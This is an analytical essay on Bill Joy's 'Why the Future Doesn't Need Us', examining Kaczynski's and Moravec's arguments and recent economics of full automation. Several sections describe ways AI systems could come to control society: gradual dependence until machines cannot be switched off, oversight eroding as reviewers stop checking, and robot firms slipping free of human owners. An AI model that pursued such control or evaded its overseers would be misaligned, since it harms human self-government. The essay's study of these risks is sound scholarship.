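# Human obsolescence in Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

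## Bill Joy, his essay and the different ways to lose a future

*Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* is an essay by the American computer engineer Bill Joy, published as the cover story of the April 2000 issue of the technology magazine *Wired*. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the building of materials and machines atom by atom) might drive humanity extinct in the 21st century, and that scientists should give up the most dangerous parts of this research. But he started from a less dramatic prospect, in which machines do everything better than people do, so that people have no work, no say in decisions and perhaps no way to pay for food.

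The issue went on sale on Monday 13 March 2000, with the web version due a day later. Joy had worked on the essay for six months and it filled 24 magazine pages, according to Garreau's Washington Post report, *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (2000). Joy told Garreau that he meant the essay to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb.

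### Who was giving the warning

Joy was 45 and had spent his working life on the software and chips behind the internet. The son of two Michigan schoolteachers, he helped pay for his engineering degree by cooking on the midnight shift at a restaurant, as he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011). In the mid-1970s he moved to Berkeley for graduate school and began working on Unix, an operating system from Bell Labs. The leading computing universities had each written their own incompatible system for their large machines, but Berkeley had a small machine that ran Unix, so Joy and his colleagues improved Unix. He posted copies on tape to anyone who sent $50. Later versions included the internet's communication protocols, and the Pentagon's research agency paid for part of the work because it wanted one system that all its laboratories could share. The museum's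 short biography of Joy describes Berkeley Unix as the first operating system with those protocols built in.

In 1982 Joy became the fourth founder of Sun Microsystems, a maker of workstations and servers, and by 2000 he was its chief scientist. He co-designed its microprocessors and helped to create Java, a programming language whose programs run unchanged on any operating system. Three months before the essay came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Pied Piper of Technology* (1999) reported more than a million registered Java developers. It also quoted Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Netscape, as saying he knew of nobody else who could design a chip, write an operating system and invent a language. From 1997 Joy was also co-chairman of the Presidential Information Technology Advisory Committee, according to BenBella Books' author page *Bill Joy*.

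Joy's essay repeated an old warning about runaway technology, but the warning came from a new source. Markoff (2000) pointed out in the New York Times that such warnings had until then come mostly from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, while people in the computer industry almost all expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. Some early readers also stressed Joy's standing. cisler (2000), in *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, a post to the nettime mailing list, recommended the essay for Joy's credentials and added that others had already made its points. On another list, McCullagh (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, passed on a message from Peter Trei of RSA Security, who urged people to take Joy seriously because he had "reputation capital to burn".

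That reputation was for computing. On genetics and nanotechnology, Joy relied on books and on conversations with scientists he knew, and he says plainly that he enters the subject as a generalist. He had learned something more modest, and probably more reliable, from his own decades of trying to make software dependable, which was that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. He also had not turned against his industry. The same month, as Markoff noted, Joy had a mostly optimistic cover article in Fortune about the near future of computing.

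### The conversation at Lake Tahoe

Joy dates his unease to one evening in the autumn of 1998, during Telecosm, a technology conference run by the writer George Gilder. Both he and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for the first reading machine for the blind, were speaking there. In *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, Dembski (2021) places the meeting at Lake Tahoe, where he moderated a discussion of Kurzweil's forthcoming book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book predicted that within about thirty years people would scan their brains and live on as programs on computers.

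Joy missed that session. He was sitting in the hotel bar afterwards with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and he and Searle resumed their argument from the panel. By Joy's account, Kurzweil said that technical progress would speed up until people became robots or fused with them, and Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's judgement, and Kurzweil considered them a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him part of the book to read, and after reading it Joy was sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

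Kurzweil (2001), in *The 21st Century*, the text of a talk from November 2000, confirms that the conversation took place in a bar and who was there. He says he had expected his dispute with Searle to cause more controversy than anything he told Joy. Searle's objection was about whether a machine can have experiences. Joy's worry did not depend on the answer, since a machine without any inner life could still do a person's job or kill them.

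Joy had begun to worry about technology before that evening. In 1989 he told a nanotechnology conference that scientists could not simply do their science and ignore the ethics. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon, and he went back to software. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical, and his worry about nanotechnology returned, adding to the one that began that evening.

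### The essay in outline

After the hotel bar scene, Joy turns to the passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled him most. Kurzweil had taken it from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. It argues that intelligent machines would leave ordinary people either dependent or superfluous. Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to outcompete human beings for the necessities of life. Joy showed both passages to friends, and he flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers whose scientific knowledge he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis responded with Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with robots, and said that the change would come gradually and that people would get used to it.

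Joy was not reassured, and he asks why so few others were worried. Part of his answer is that people had grown used to breakthroughs and had missed what set the new technologies apart: **self-replication**, the ability of an organism or a machine to make copies of itself. A bomb goes off once, but if a device copies itself every day and its copies do the same, there are more than a billion of them after thirty days, and whoever released the first has no obvious way to recall the rest. Computer viruses already spread like this, but they could at worst disable a machine or a network. Joy feared that the same process could damage living bodies and the soil.

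The technologies Joy had in mind were genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he shortens to **GNR**. He contrasts them with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Governments built most of those weapons, in large facilities, and nuclear weapons also required rare materials and secret information. Companies were developing GNR technologies for profit. Joy expected that knowledge alone would one day be enough to misuse them, so that a small group or a single person could cause harm that had once required a state.

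The essay then turns to a long autobiographical section, meant partly to show that Joy was not a Luddite, which leads to his forecast. He had believed that computer chips would keep improving at their usual rate only until about 2010. Molecular electronics changed his mind, and he now expected machines in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, a doubling roughly every eighteen months. He thought this would be enough for the robots that Kurzweil and Moravec described, which meant that his own tools might help to build a replacement for his species.

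Joy then discusses the three fields in turn. Robotics offers the hope that machines will do people's work and that people will escape death by moving their minds into machines. Joy calls this transfer "downloading", though the usual word is now "uploading". He sees several problems in genetic engineering and most fears a deliberately designed plague. In nanotechnology, he fears "gray goo", tiny artificial replicators that could spread like pollen and consume the living world, perhaps after only a laboratory accident.

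Joy's precedent is the atomic bomb. Physicists began working on it because they feared Hitler would get it first, and they continued after Germany surrendered. Before the first test, they worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Joy concludes that such a project gains its own momentum, and he thinks commercial competition could provide that momentum just as war did.

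Joy cites two estimates of humanity's chances. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, a self-described optimist, gave humanity a better than even chance of coming through. These estimates are weak evidence, because Joy attaches no time span to either and neither is a measurement. At most, they show that two people who had thought about the question did not consider the danger remote.

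Joy considers two ways to escape the dangers and rejects both. Emigration into space would abandon most people, and the emigrants might well take the dangers with them. Defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the whole biosphere, would be about as dangerous as whatever they guarded against. He instead proposes **relinquishment**, which means giving up development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model is the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. The 1972 treaty against such weapons later built on that decision. He admits that the same approach would be harder with GNR, because the commercial and dangerous uses are difficult to tell apart, and that inspection on the necessary scale would require companies to give up some secrecy and everyone to give up some privacy. Joy closes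 by asking what people should want instead of endless growth and near immortality, drawing on Thoreau, the French writer Jacques Attali and the Dalai Lama.

### Four outcomes under one word

Joy remarks that the figures from Leslie and Kurzweil leave out many terrible outcomes short of extinction. Another problem, which he does not mention, is that the stories he has told by that point do not all describe the same event, and "extinction" fits some of them much better than others.

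One way to lose the future is destruction, in which an accident, a weapon or a runaway replicator such as gray goo kills people. For example, a biologist with a grievance could build a virus in a rented laboratory and release it at an airport, killing most of the world's population within a year. Destruction doesn't require a machine that is smarter than a person or has goals of its own.

Moravec's story is about prices. Suppose a robot company can earn ten times as much from a field as a farmer can earn by growing wheat on it. The company outbids him for the field, and then other companies like it outbid him for fuel, water and finally a place to live. No one has broken the law, but he starves because he has nothing left to sell that anyone wants to buy. If the same thing happens to everyone, humanity dies out without any violence.

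The third case is obsolescence, in which people are no longer needed for work or decisions. Nobody need starve. A retired engineer might have a comfortable flat, excellent medical care and a garden, while machines run the waterworks, hospitals and courts so well that no official can check their decisions or would dare to switch them off. His grandchildren will never hold a job or cast a vote that changes anything. The population could go on living this way for ten thousand years.

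The last possibility is that people turn into something else. An eighty-year-old woman could have her brain scanned, continue as a program, and be so pleased with the result that she persuades her friends to do the same. A century later, the last biological human dies of old age. Hillis, who told Kurzweil that he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200, might say that everybody had survived. Joy doubts that the resulting programs would be human, or the same people.

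Extinction, meaning the end of biological humanity, can come about through plague, unaffordable prices or uploading. It does not happen to the engineer's grandchildren, whose lives Kaczynski's passage describes at most length. Supersession means that machines take humanity's place as the leading or only intelligent beings. The farmer's robots and the woman's uploaded friends have superseded humanity, but the virus has not, because it leaves nobody in charge. The engineer's case depends on who controls the machines. If a few hundred human owners still give the orders, most people are obsolete but the human species is not.

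The remedies differ as well. Keeping the recipe for a virus secret might prevent the plague, but it would do nothing for the farmer. Taxing the robot companies could keep the farmer alive, and his life would then be roughly like the retired engineer's. The woman and her friends may not need a remedy, because they chose what happened to them and are pleased with it.

The heading printed in Wired conflates these cases. It makes two separate claims, that the future does not need us (in the title) and that the three technologies "are threatening to make humans an endangered species" (in the subtitle). Magazine editors often write such lines, so the exact wording should not be given much weight. Still, the two claims are independent. Horses lost nearly all their work to engines and are in no danger of dying out. Honeybees do work that farmers would struggle to replace, and a new disease could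 still wipe them out. An argument that humans will be unneeded therefore does not show that they will be in danger of extinction, or vice versa. Joy plainly feared that people would be killed. It is less clear whether he would have objected to machines taking humanity's place if nobody died, or whether being superseded alarmed him only because he expected it to end in death.

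## Kaczynski's argument that people would become superfluous

In the passage that troubled Joy most, Theodore Kaczynski describes four possible futures, only one of which clearly requires anyone to kill. The passage is paragraphs 172 to 174 of *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), a manifesto signed "FC", for Freedom Club. The Washington Post printed it on 19 September 1995, after its author had threatened to send another bomb unless a newspaper published it. The author turned out to be Kaczynski, a mathematician whose bombing campaign lasted 17 years. Kurzweil reprinted all three paragraphs with a few small changes of wording.

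Kaczynski's argument rests on an assumption that Kurzweil left out. In paragraph 171, Kaczynski supposes that industrial society survives its troubles and that its "bugs" eventually get worked out. He is therefore describing what he thinks would happen if technology succeeded.

### The passage step by step

Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. Large systems of machines would then do all the work, and no human effort would be needed. He thinks people would either let the machines make decisions without oversight or keep control of them.

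Kaczynski does not predict what independent machines would do, because he thinks nobody could guess. He does explain how they might come to be in charge without people surrendering power or machines seizing it. People would let machines make decisions because the machines' decisions were better. A city might hand over its traffic lights, then its power supply, then its budget, and see an improvement each time. Meanwhile, society would grow more complicated, until no human could take the decisions back and make them intelligently. By then people could not switch the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that doing so would amount to suicide.

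Kaczynski argued that if people keep control of the machines, an ordinary man may still run his own car and computer, but a tiny elite will run the large systems, as he thought it already did in 1995. Better techniques would give the elite more power over everyone else, and it would no longer need their labour, so most people would become "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the majority had died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would look after everybody, supervise the raising of children, give each person a wholesome hobby and treat anyone who was dissatisfied.

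| Who decides | What happens to most people | Does anyone kill them? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Unknown, but they cannot safely switch the machines off | Kaczynski makes no prediction |
| A ruthless elite | Extermination | Yes |
| A humane elite | Fewer births until the majority has died out | No |
| A soft-hearted elite | Comfortable lives without purpose or freedom | No |

People are obsolete in all four cases, but machines supersede humanity only in the first. The species survives even the extermination, because the elite remains. The falling birth rate is the hardest case to judge. Nobody dies early, but after a century or so billions of people have no descendants. Someone who objected only to killing would find little wrong with this case except the propaganda used to lower the birth rate.

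In the next two paragraphs, Kaczynski reaches similar conclusions without supposing that machines do everything. In one scenario, artificial intelligence fails, but machines still take over the simpler tasks. This leaves a growing surplus of less able workers, while those with jobs have to be ever better trained and more docile. In the other, machines do all the important work and people keep busy by shining each other's shoes, driving each other around in taxis and waiting on each other's tables. Kaczynski calls this "a thoroughly contemptible way for the human race to end up", so he evidently did not think that having a job was what people needed. He did not claim that his list of scenarios was complete, but he could think of no plausible alternative that was any better.

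### The power process

In paragraph 174, Kaczynski writes that the soft-hearted elite would have to engineer people to remove "their need for the power process" or divert it into a harmless hobby. Neither Kurzweil nor Joy explains the term, which Kaczynski had defined about 140 paragraphs earlier. The **power process** consists of having a goal, making an effort and attaining the goal. Kaczynski believed that everyone needs to go through this process and to succeed reasonably often, probably for biological reasons. He thought most people also need autonomy, meaning that they act on their own initiative and under their own direction. Half a dozen people who agree on a goal and achieve it together have enough autonomy, but people who carry out rigid orders from above do not.

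Kaczynski argues that getting what one wants without effort is not enough to satisfy people. He imagines a man who can have anything by wishing for it. The man has a lot of fun at first, then grows bored and demoralised, and may end up clinically depressed. According to Kaczynski, leisured aristocracies also became bored and demoralised, whereas those that had to fight to keep their power did not. The people under the good shepherds would be in the same position as this man, because everything they need would come to them without effort.

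Kaczynski thought hobbies would not solve the problem because they are usually "surrogate activities", which people pursue merely to have a goal to work towards. His example is Emperor Hirohito, who became a distinguished marine biologist. Kaczynski asked whether Hirohito would have felt seriously deprived by knowing less about the anatomy of sea animals if he had instead spent most of his time on varied and interesting work to stay alive. He was fairly certain that Hirohito would not. By this test, most science, sport, art and career-climbing are largely surrogate activities, and Kaczynski thought they satisfied most people less than real goals did. He also thought that modern employment demanded little more than obedience. On this view, industrial society had already disrupted the power process, and intelligent machines would complete the disruption.

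Kaczynski's evidence for this theory is thin. One reason he gives for thinking surrogate activities unsatisfying is that people absorbed in them never rest, as when a scientist solves one problem and moves on to the next. But a peasant also has to sow again after each harvest, and Kaczynski does not conclude that farming is unsatisfying. He admits that many people say they get far more fulfilment from surrogate activities than from meeting their physical needs, but he answers that meeting those needs has become trivially easy and that people now do it as parts of a huge social machine. This may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because he can explain any claim of contentment without revising the theory.

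In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Tihamer Toth-Fejel (2000), an engineer who had worked in artificial intelligence, reprinted Joy's essay with his own comments between the lines. He thought it idiotic to suppose that people would have nothing to do when they had a galaxy to settle, huge gaps in their knowledge and billions of other people to love. Kaczynski could call settling the galaxy and filling those gaps surrogate activities. He did not count love as one, but thought it took too little effort to meet the need. So the two men disagree about whether a goal that people choose can matter to them as much as one they cannot avoid. Many scientists and athletes live as though it can, so "purposeless" is too strong a word for life under the good shepherds.

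The charge that these people would not be free is harder to answer. An astronomer whose guardians would treat her for discontent is not free, however much she enjoys astronomy. Kaczynski concedes that the engineered population might be happy, but says it would still have been reduced to "the status of domestic animals". Elsewhere he ranks freedom and dignity above a long life or the avoidance of pain. He wanted industrial society to collapse, even though he expected many people to die if the collapse was sudden. He clearly considered obsolescence a harm in itself, and perhaps a worse one than death.

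### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil printed the passage under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" and put Kaczynski's name after the last line. Readers of the book must turn the page to see the name, so they read the whole argument before learning who wrote it.

Kurzweil granted that textile machines had ruined the original Luddites, the English weavers who broke them in the 1810s, but he argued that automation had since created more and better jobs than it destroyed. By his figures, about 12 million Americans had jobs in 1870 and 126 million in 1998, while output per head had grown at least tenfold. The new jobs needed more skill, which workers learned in school.

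These figures apply to ordinary automation, but Kaczynski had supposed machines that do everything better than people, which would leave a retrained weaver no better job to move up to. Kurzweil accepted much of this premise. He expected the skills in demand to rise eventually beyond the reach of any human being, however well educated, and concluded that people would have to merge with their technology to keep pace.

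Kurzweil's book also contains conversations with an imaginary reader, who is uncomfortable with Kaczynski as a spokesman for critics of technology. Kurzweil replies that he was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with. He agrees that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and throw out the bad, since modern medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing. Unlike Kaczynski, he thinks the gains are worth the risks, though he concedes that he cannot easily demonstrate this. He thinks a return to nature is impossible because there are so many people and so little nature left. When the reader asks whether humanity has already drifted into dependence on computers, he answers that it has, but that intelligent machines do not exist yet.

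### What Joy took from the passage

Joy also withheld the author's name, both in his essay and when he showed the passage to friends, and he watched their reactions as they learned who had written it. He wrote that he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage", but he changed the argument when he explained that merit.

Joy describes Kaczynski's vision as one of unintended consequences and relates it to Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will. His examples are bacteria that became resistant to overused antibiotics and malarial mosquitoes that became resistant to DDT. He suggests that such consequences occur because complex systems have many interacting parts, so any change spreads in ways that are hard to predict.

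Kaczynski does make an argument about unintended consequences, but in paragraph 170. He says that genetically engineered crops, meant to end famine, would let the population keep growing, and that crowding would then cause stress and aggression. In paragraph 171 he sets such troubles aside. The machines in the drift story make people dependent by working extremely well, unlike an antibiotic that no longer kills bacteria. Joy's description still loosely fits that story, because nobody intended the dependence. It does not fit the story about the elite, because extermination, the planned fall in births and the supervised contentment are all policies that somebody chooses.

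The change bears on what Joy feared. More careful engineering might prevent a malfunction, but it would not help people who are superfluous in a system that works as its owners intend. Joy's examples also concern disease, which kills people. Viewing the danger this way let him agree that Kaczynski had seen something important without deciding whether people kept comfortably, like domestic animals, had been harmed. He did call the whole scenario dystopian, though, and he quoted the last branch in full when he could have stopped at the extermination.

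### The objection to quoting a murderer

One of Kaczynski's bombs gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. Joy says he is no apologist for Kaczynski and calls the crimes murderous and criminally insane. But he also says that calling Kaczynski a Luddite is not enough to dismiss his argument, which Joy felt compelled to confront. Joy is logically right, since the soundness of an account of how people come to depend on machines does not depend on who wrote it.

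Joy's answer does not address a second objection, that quoting the manifesto rewards the violence. The public had the manifesto only because Kaczynski threatened to kill again. The Attorney General and the director of the FBI had recommended publication, and this helped to catch him, because his brother recognised something in the text. In a footnote, Joy agrees with Gelernter, who called publication a tough decision and said he would have told the newspapers not to publish, but guessed he was glad they had not asked him. Kaczynski had already been caught when Wired reprinted three paragraphs of the manifesto in 2000, and Joy does not explain why Gelernter's doubts should not apply to that reprinting.

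By quoting Kaczynski, Joy took some risk of making him respectable. Feral House, the publisher of Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery*, listed Joy in the book among "technophiles" who had expressed regard for Kaczynski's writing. When it quoted Joy, it replaced "this single passage" with "[Kaczynski's writing]" and dropped the sentence about murder and insanity without marking the omission. The altered quotation makes Joy, who had found merit in three paragraphs, appear to approve of everything Kaczynski wrote.

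Toth-Fejel was more worried that Joy had accepted the premises. He thought Kaczynski had followed the same premises logically and become the Unabomber. In his view, both men measured people by what they do instead of what they are, as the Nazis did when they spoke of "useless mouths". This is a doubtful reading of paragraph 174, where Kaczynski predicts how an elite would regard people it did not need. His own complaint is that those people would lose their freedom.

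To get from the passage to bombings, one would also have to believe that reform is hopeless and that violence would work. Writing as FC, Kaczynski insisted that no law, institution or ethical code could protect permanently against a technology, because the arrangement would eventually break down and the technology would still exist. Relinquishment is such an arrangement, so by proposing it Joy rejected the belief that reform is hopeless, which the case for revolution depends on. Toth-Fejel still has a point that an elite who firmly believed that every person matters equally would not treat anyone as a burden. But once the elite needed nobody's labour, that belief might be everyone else's only protection.

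### Does handing over decisions mean losing control?

Of the four branches, the drift into dependence has probably held up best. It doesn't require malicious people or machines, and in 2025 researchers developed a similar idea under the name "gradual disempowerment". However, Kaczynski moves quickly from saying that people depend on the machines to saying that the machines are in effective control. People can depend on a machine without being controlled by it. Many residents of a city might die if its water pumps were switched off for a month, but officials still decide who gets water and at what price, and engineers can replace one pump while the others keep running. People could depend on intelligent machines in the same way, as long as they still set the aims, could tell whether the machines were pursuing those aims, and had something to replace a machine with.

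Kaczynski is right that delegating work to machines can end in a loss of control, but this happens because people stop checking the work and lose their skills, which a company can notice and resist. A software company can keep control even if machines write nearly all its code, as long as its staff decide what each product should do, read the changes before release and could feasibly go back to writing code by hand. But after ten thousand sound changes in a row, a reviewer who used to spend an hour on each one might spend a minute. New recruits might never learn to write the code themselves, and managers might start asking the machine which product to build because its suggestions sell better. The company would then have lost control without anyone deciding to give it up, and it might not notice until it wanted to go against the machine's recommendation.

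Toth-Fejel objects that dependence is a choice, and he points to the Amish, but resisting may put people at a disadvantage. Kaczynski's best answer is the example of the car in paragraph 127, which Kurzweil did not reprint. At first a person could buy a car or go on walking. As cars multiplied, cities changed until most people no longer lived within walking distance of their jobs and shops, and even those who had never wanted a car had to drive or take public transport. The buyers' free choices together took away an option from everybody else. In the same way, a company that insists on human judgement could lose its customers to rivals that do not. The Amish show that a close community can refuse a technology if its members share the burden, but a single firm among competitors is in a much weaker position.

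The example of the car also counts against Kaczynski's argument. He lists driving tests, licences and traffic laws as restrictions on freedom, which they are, but they also show people making rules for a technology they could no longer do without. Regulating machines that give advice may be harder, because the officials writing the rules would be asking the machines what to write.

Toth-Fejel also replies that people who understood intelligence well enough to build it into machines could increase their own. This would help if both became possible at about the same time, but engineers often get something to work before they understand why it works.

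Joy's long struggle to make software reliable casts doubt on an earlier step in Kaczynski's argument, that machines would make better decisions than people. Unreliable machines might slow the drift into dependence, since people would see the mistakes and take decisions back. But if the worst faults appeared only after everyone had forgotten how to do the work, people would be stuck with a failing system. This outcome would be closer to the future Joy described than to Kaczynski's, in which everything works.

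## Moravec's argument that robots would outcompete people

In Kaczynski's futures, people's fate depends on who makes the decisions. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that prices alone could drive humans to extinction. Joy found Moravec's book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1998) at about the time he was showing friends the Kaczynski passage, and thought it "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument".

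In the passage Joy quotes, Moravec begins with the marsupials of South America, which included pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. Ten million years ago, he writes, a sunken isthmus at Panama separated the continent from North America. When the isthmus rose, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems came down from the north and eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

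Moravec expected superior robots to affect people in the same way if the market were completely free. Robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, driving the price of all three "beyond human reach". People who could not afford the necessities of life would be "squeezed out of existence". But he thought there was probably "some breathing room", because real markets are not completely free. Governments collect taxes, which they could use to support people in high style on what the robots produced, perhaps for a long while.

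In Moravec's argument, robot companies can displace people just by outbidding them, as the farmer was outbid for his field. Nobody has to attack people or want them dead. The companies are bidding against each other, and they would bid just as high if nobody were using the land.

### What happened in South America

Moravec's natural history is wrong in several places. Most geologists think the land bridge was complete about three million years ago, though some argue for a much earlier connection. A few mammals had crossed between the continents well before that, and the exchange as a whole took millions of years, not the few thousand he gives. South America had no pouched deer. Its large plant-eaters were mostly native placental mammals, as were its giant sloths. Marsupials and their close relatives made up many of the smaller animals and most of the mammalian predators, including one with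 sabre teeth.

These predators are the closest match to Moravec's tigers, but the fossils do not fit his explanation. They had long been declining, and the last large ones seem to have died out before the big northern cats arrived, so the cats can hardly have outcompeted them. Palaeontologists have suggested a cooling climate, changes in vegetation and the loss of prey, but have not settled on one cause. Northern mammals did do better overall. Roughly half the genera of land mammals in South America today descend from northern immigrants, and competition may explain part of this. But more than a hundred species of marsupial still live in the Americas, and one opossum has spread as far north as Canada.

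Moravec says that species almost never survive an encounter with a superior competitor. Even an accurate version of this claim would not prove much, because biologists usually determine which competitor was superior by seeing which one survived.

Moravec mentions a better example in parentheses, the countless species that humans have affected. Orangutans in Borneo, for instance, lose their forest because the land earns more under oil palms. The plantation companies have nothing against orangutans, but orangutans cannot pay for the land. Many of the remaining orangutans live in forest that the government has closed to plantations. This example shows both the pressure of the market and the breathing room that government limits on it can provide, and it does not depend on what happened in Panama.

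### A robot that costs less than a person's keep

Some invented numbers illustrate the economic half of the argument. Suppose a warehouse worker needs $60 a day for food, rent, heating and medicine. If she works ten hours a day, she must earn at least $6 an hour. A robot that does the same job at the same speed costs $60,000 and lasts for 30,000 hours, which comes to $2 an hour, and electricity and repairs add another $1. Once employers can buy this robot, none of them will pay her more than $3 an hour. At that wage, she would have to work twenty hours a day to meet her needs.

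So far nothing the worker buys has risen in price, and cheap robots should make many things cheaper. If robots also do the farming, building and delivering, her expenses might fall from $60 a day to $25, and she could live on $3 an hour. Moravec's argument therefore depends on the things robots cannot make cheaper. Once robots build other robots, the cost of a robot is essentially the cost of the materials, energy and space it uses, and the cost of keeping a person alive is made up of much the same things. In the long run, the worker can support herself by working only if she needs no more of them than a robot that does her day's work. Higher energy prices would raise her wage, because the robot would cost more to run, but they would not solve her problem, because her food and heating would also cost more.

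A human body runs on only about 100 watts, but it has to get that energy from food. A wheat field turns well under one percent of the sunlight that falls on it into grain, while a solar panel turns about a fifth into electricity. Unless each robot uses far more power than a person, an acre of land will support more robots with solar panels than people with wheat.

Suppose that 100 million people are in the worker's position and can earn nothing, and that robots produce $11 trillion worth of goods a year. Supporting everyone at $60 a day would cost about $2.2 trillion a year, so a 20 percent tax on the robots' output would pay for it. The required rate is the number of people multiplied by the yearly cost of supporting one, divided by robot output, so growth makes the pension easier to afford only if output rises faster than the cost of living. If output grew tenfold while the cost of living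 stayed the same, the rate would fall to 2 percent. But if robot companies also bid up the price of land and energy so far that the cost of living rose twentyfold, the rate would be 40 percent.

### Gains from trade, but no living wage

David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can specialize in what it gives up least to produce. Economists use this principle, called **comparative advantage**, to answer the fear that a superior producer will leave everyone else with nothing to do. It applies to people and robots too.

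Suppose a newer robot, which still costs $3 an hour, can pack 100 boxes or repair ten phones in an hour, while the worker can pack ten boxes or repair half a phone. The robot is ten times as fast at packing and twenty times as fast at repairs, so she should pack. Each hour she spends packing saves six minutes of robot time, in which the robot can repair one more phone. Her employer therefore gains by hiring her, but will pay her at most 30 cents an hour, the cost of six minutes of robot time. She is better off with that wage than without it, but she cannot live on it.

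People could still earn high wages if robots were scarce. If a robot could pack as many boxes in six minutes as a worker packs in an hour, but every robot could instead be earning $1,000 an hour in drug research, those six minutes would be worth $100. The worker could then earn up to $100 an hour packing boxes. Optimism about wages therefore depends on robot time remaining valuable, but Moravec expected robots to be cheap and able to make more of themselves.

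Comparative advantage also assumes that each side keeps the resources it started with. A farmer who owns her land can refuse to deal with the robots and go on living as before, but a tenant farmer can't, because a robot company can offer her landlord a higher rent.

### Recent work on wages under full automation

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) worked out in *We Won't be Missed* what would happen to wages if computers could do all valuable work. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power ("compute"). He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

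Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not. In his model, computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. This seems to contradict Ricardo, since one might expect humans and computers to specialise in different bottlenecks. Restrepo answers that output from the human bottlenecks would then stay fixed while the computers' output kept growing, and economic growth would stall. Ricardo's principle also doesn't require full specialisation, because a large enough trading partner makes both goods and sets their relative price.

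In the long run, a worker competing with computers earns

wage = A × CEU

where A is the output that one more unit of compute would produce, and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute needed to replace the worker at the most computationally demanding job she can do. People in supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than this. If replacing a translator for an hour takes compute that could otherwise produce $40 worth of goods, she earns $40 an hour. Because A and CEU both settle at fixed values, she would still earn $40 if the economy became a thousand times larger. Like the 30 cents for packing boxes, her wage is the value of the machine time she saves.

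Labour's share of national income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all computers together might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. With eight billion people, labour would then receive about one part in 10²⁶ of all income. The 10⁵⁴ figure is extremely speculative, but labour's share would become tiny long before computing reached that level.

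Fortune (2026), reporting on the paper, called the long-run ceiling on wages low. It is low compared with the size of the economy, but it may not be low compared with what people earn now. Restrepo proves that, under his assumptions, total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AGI. Otherwise, a group of workers could be better off moving to a zone without AGI and producing what they used to produce. The proof covers only the total, so some workers could still lose a great deal. Wages adjust gradually if compute is scarce. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better programs, a worker's pay drops suddenly when a program masters the last task that only people with her skill could do.

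The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo admits that if production needs anything else that is limited, the people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. This is Moravec's argument about matter, energy and space. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But the warehouse worker may own no land, in which case higher returns to land would go to her landlord and would not help her buy food.

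Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raised the same weakness in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, and thought the benefit to workers "much less assured". They pointed out that Restrepo's results require AI to replace "materials, space, and energy inputs" as well as labour, which is almost Moravec's list. They also noted that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, so his proof does not show that workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. They feared that the owners of AI systems might become powerful enough to stop paying workers what their work was worth, in which case people might need government transfers to live.

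Thompson and colleagues also doubted that computing power would grow as easily as Restrepo assumes. Yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013, although the parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. If computing stayed expensive, employers might prefer people for decades, even for work that machines could do, but this would only postpone the squeeze. One host of an empiricrafting podcast put the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today at 70 percent, and raised it to 71 percent after considering Restrepo's paper. The other host stayed agnostic.

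None of this shows that the whole human species would starve, because if people own the robots, those owners could still buy food. Robot companies would squeeze out everyone only if they stopped working for human owners and bought land and energy for their own growth. Moravec expected something like this. According to *Robots* (1999), an article in The Futurist about his book, he envisaged corporations that people owned "only nominally". Competition might push companies in this direction, since a company that reinvests all its profits can grow faster than one that pays half of them to shareholders. But shareholders would first have to lose control of their companies, so prices alone are not quite enough to squeeze out everyone.

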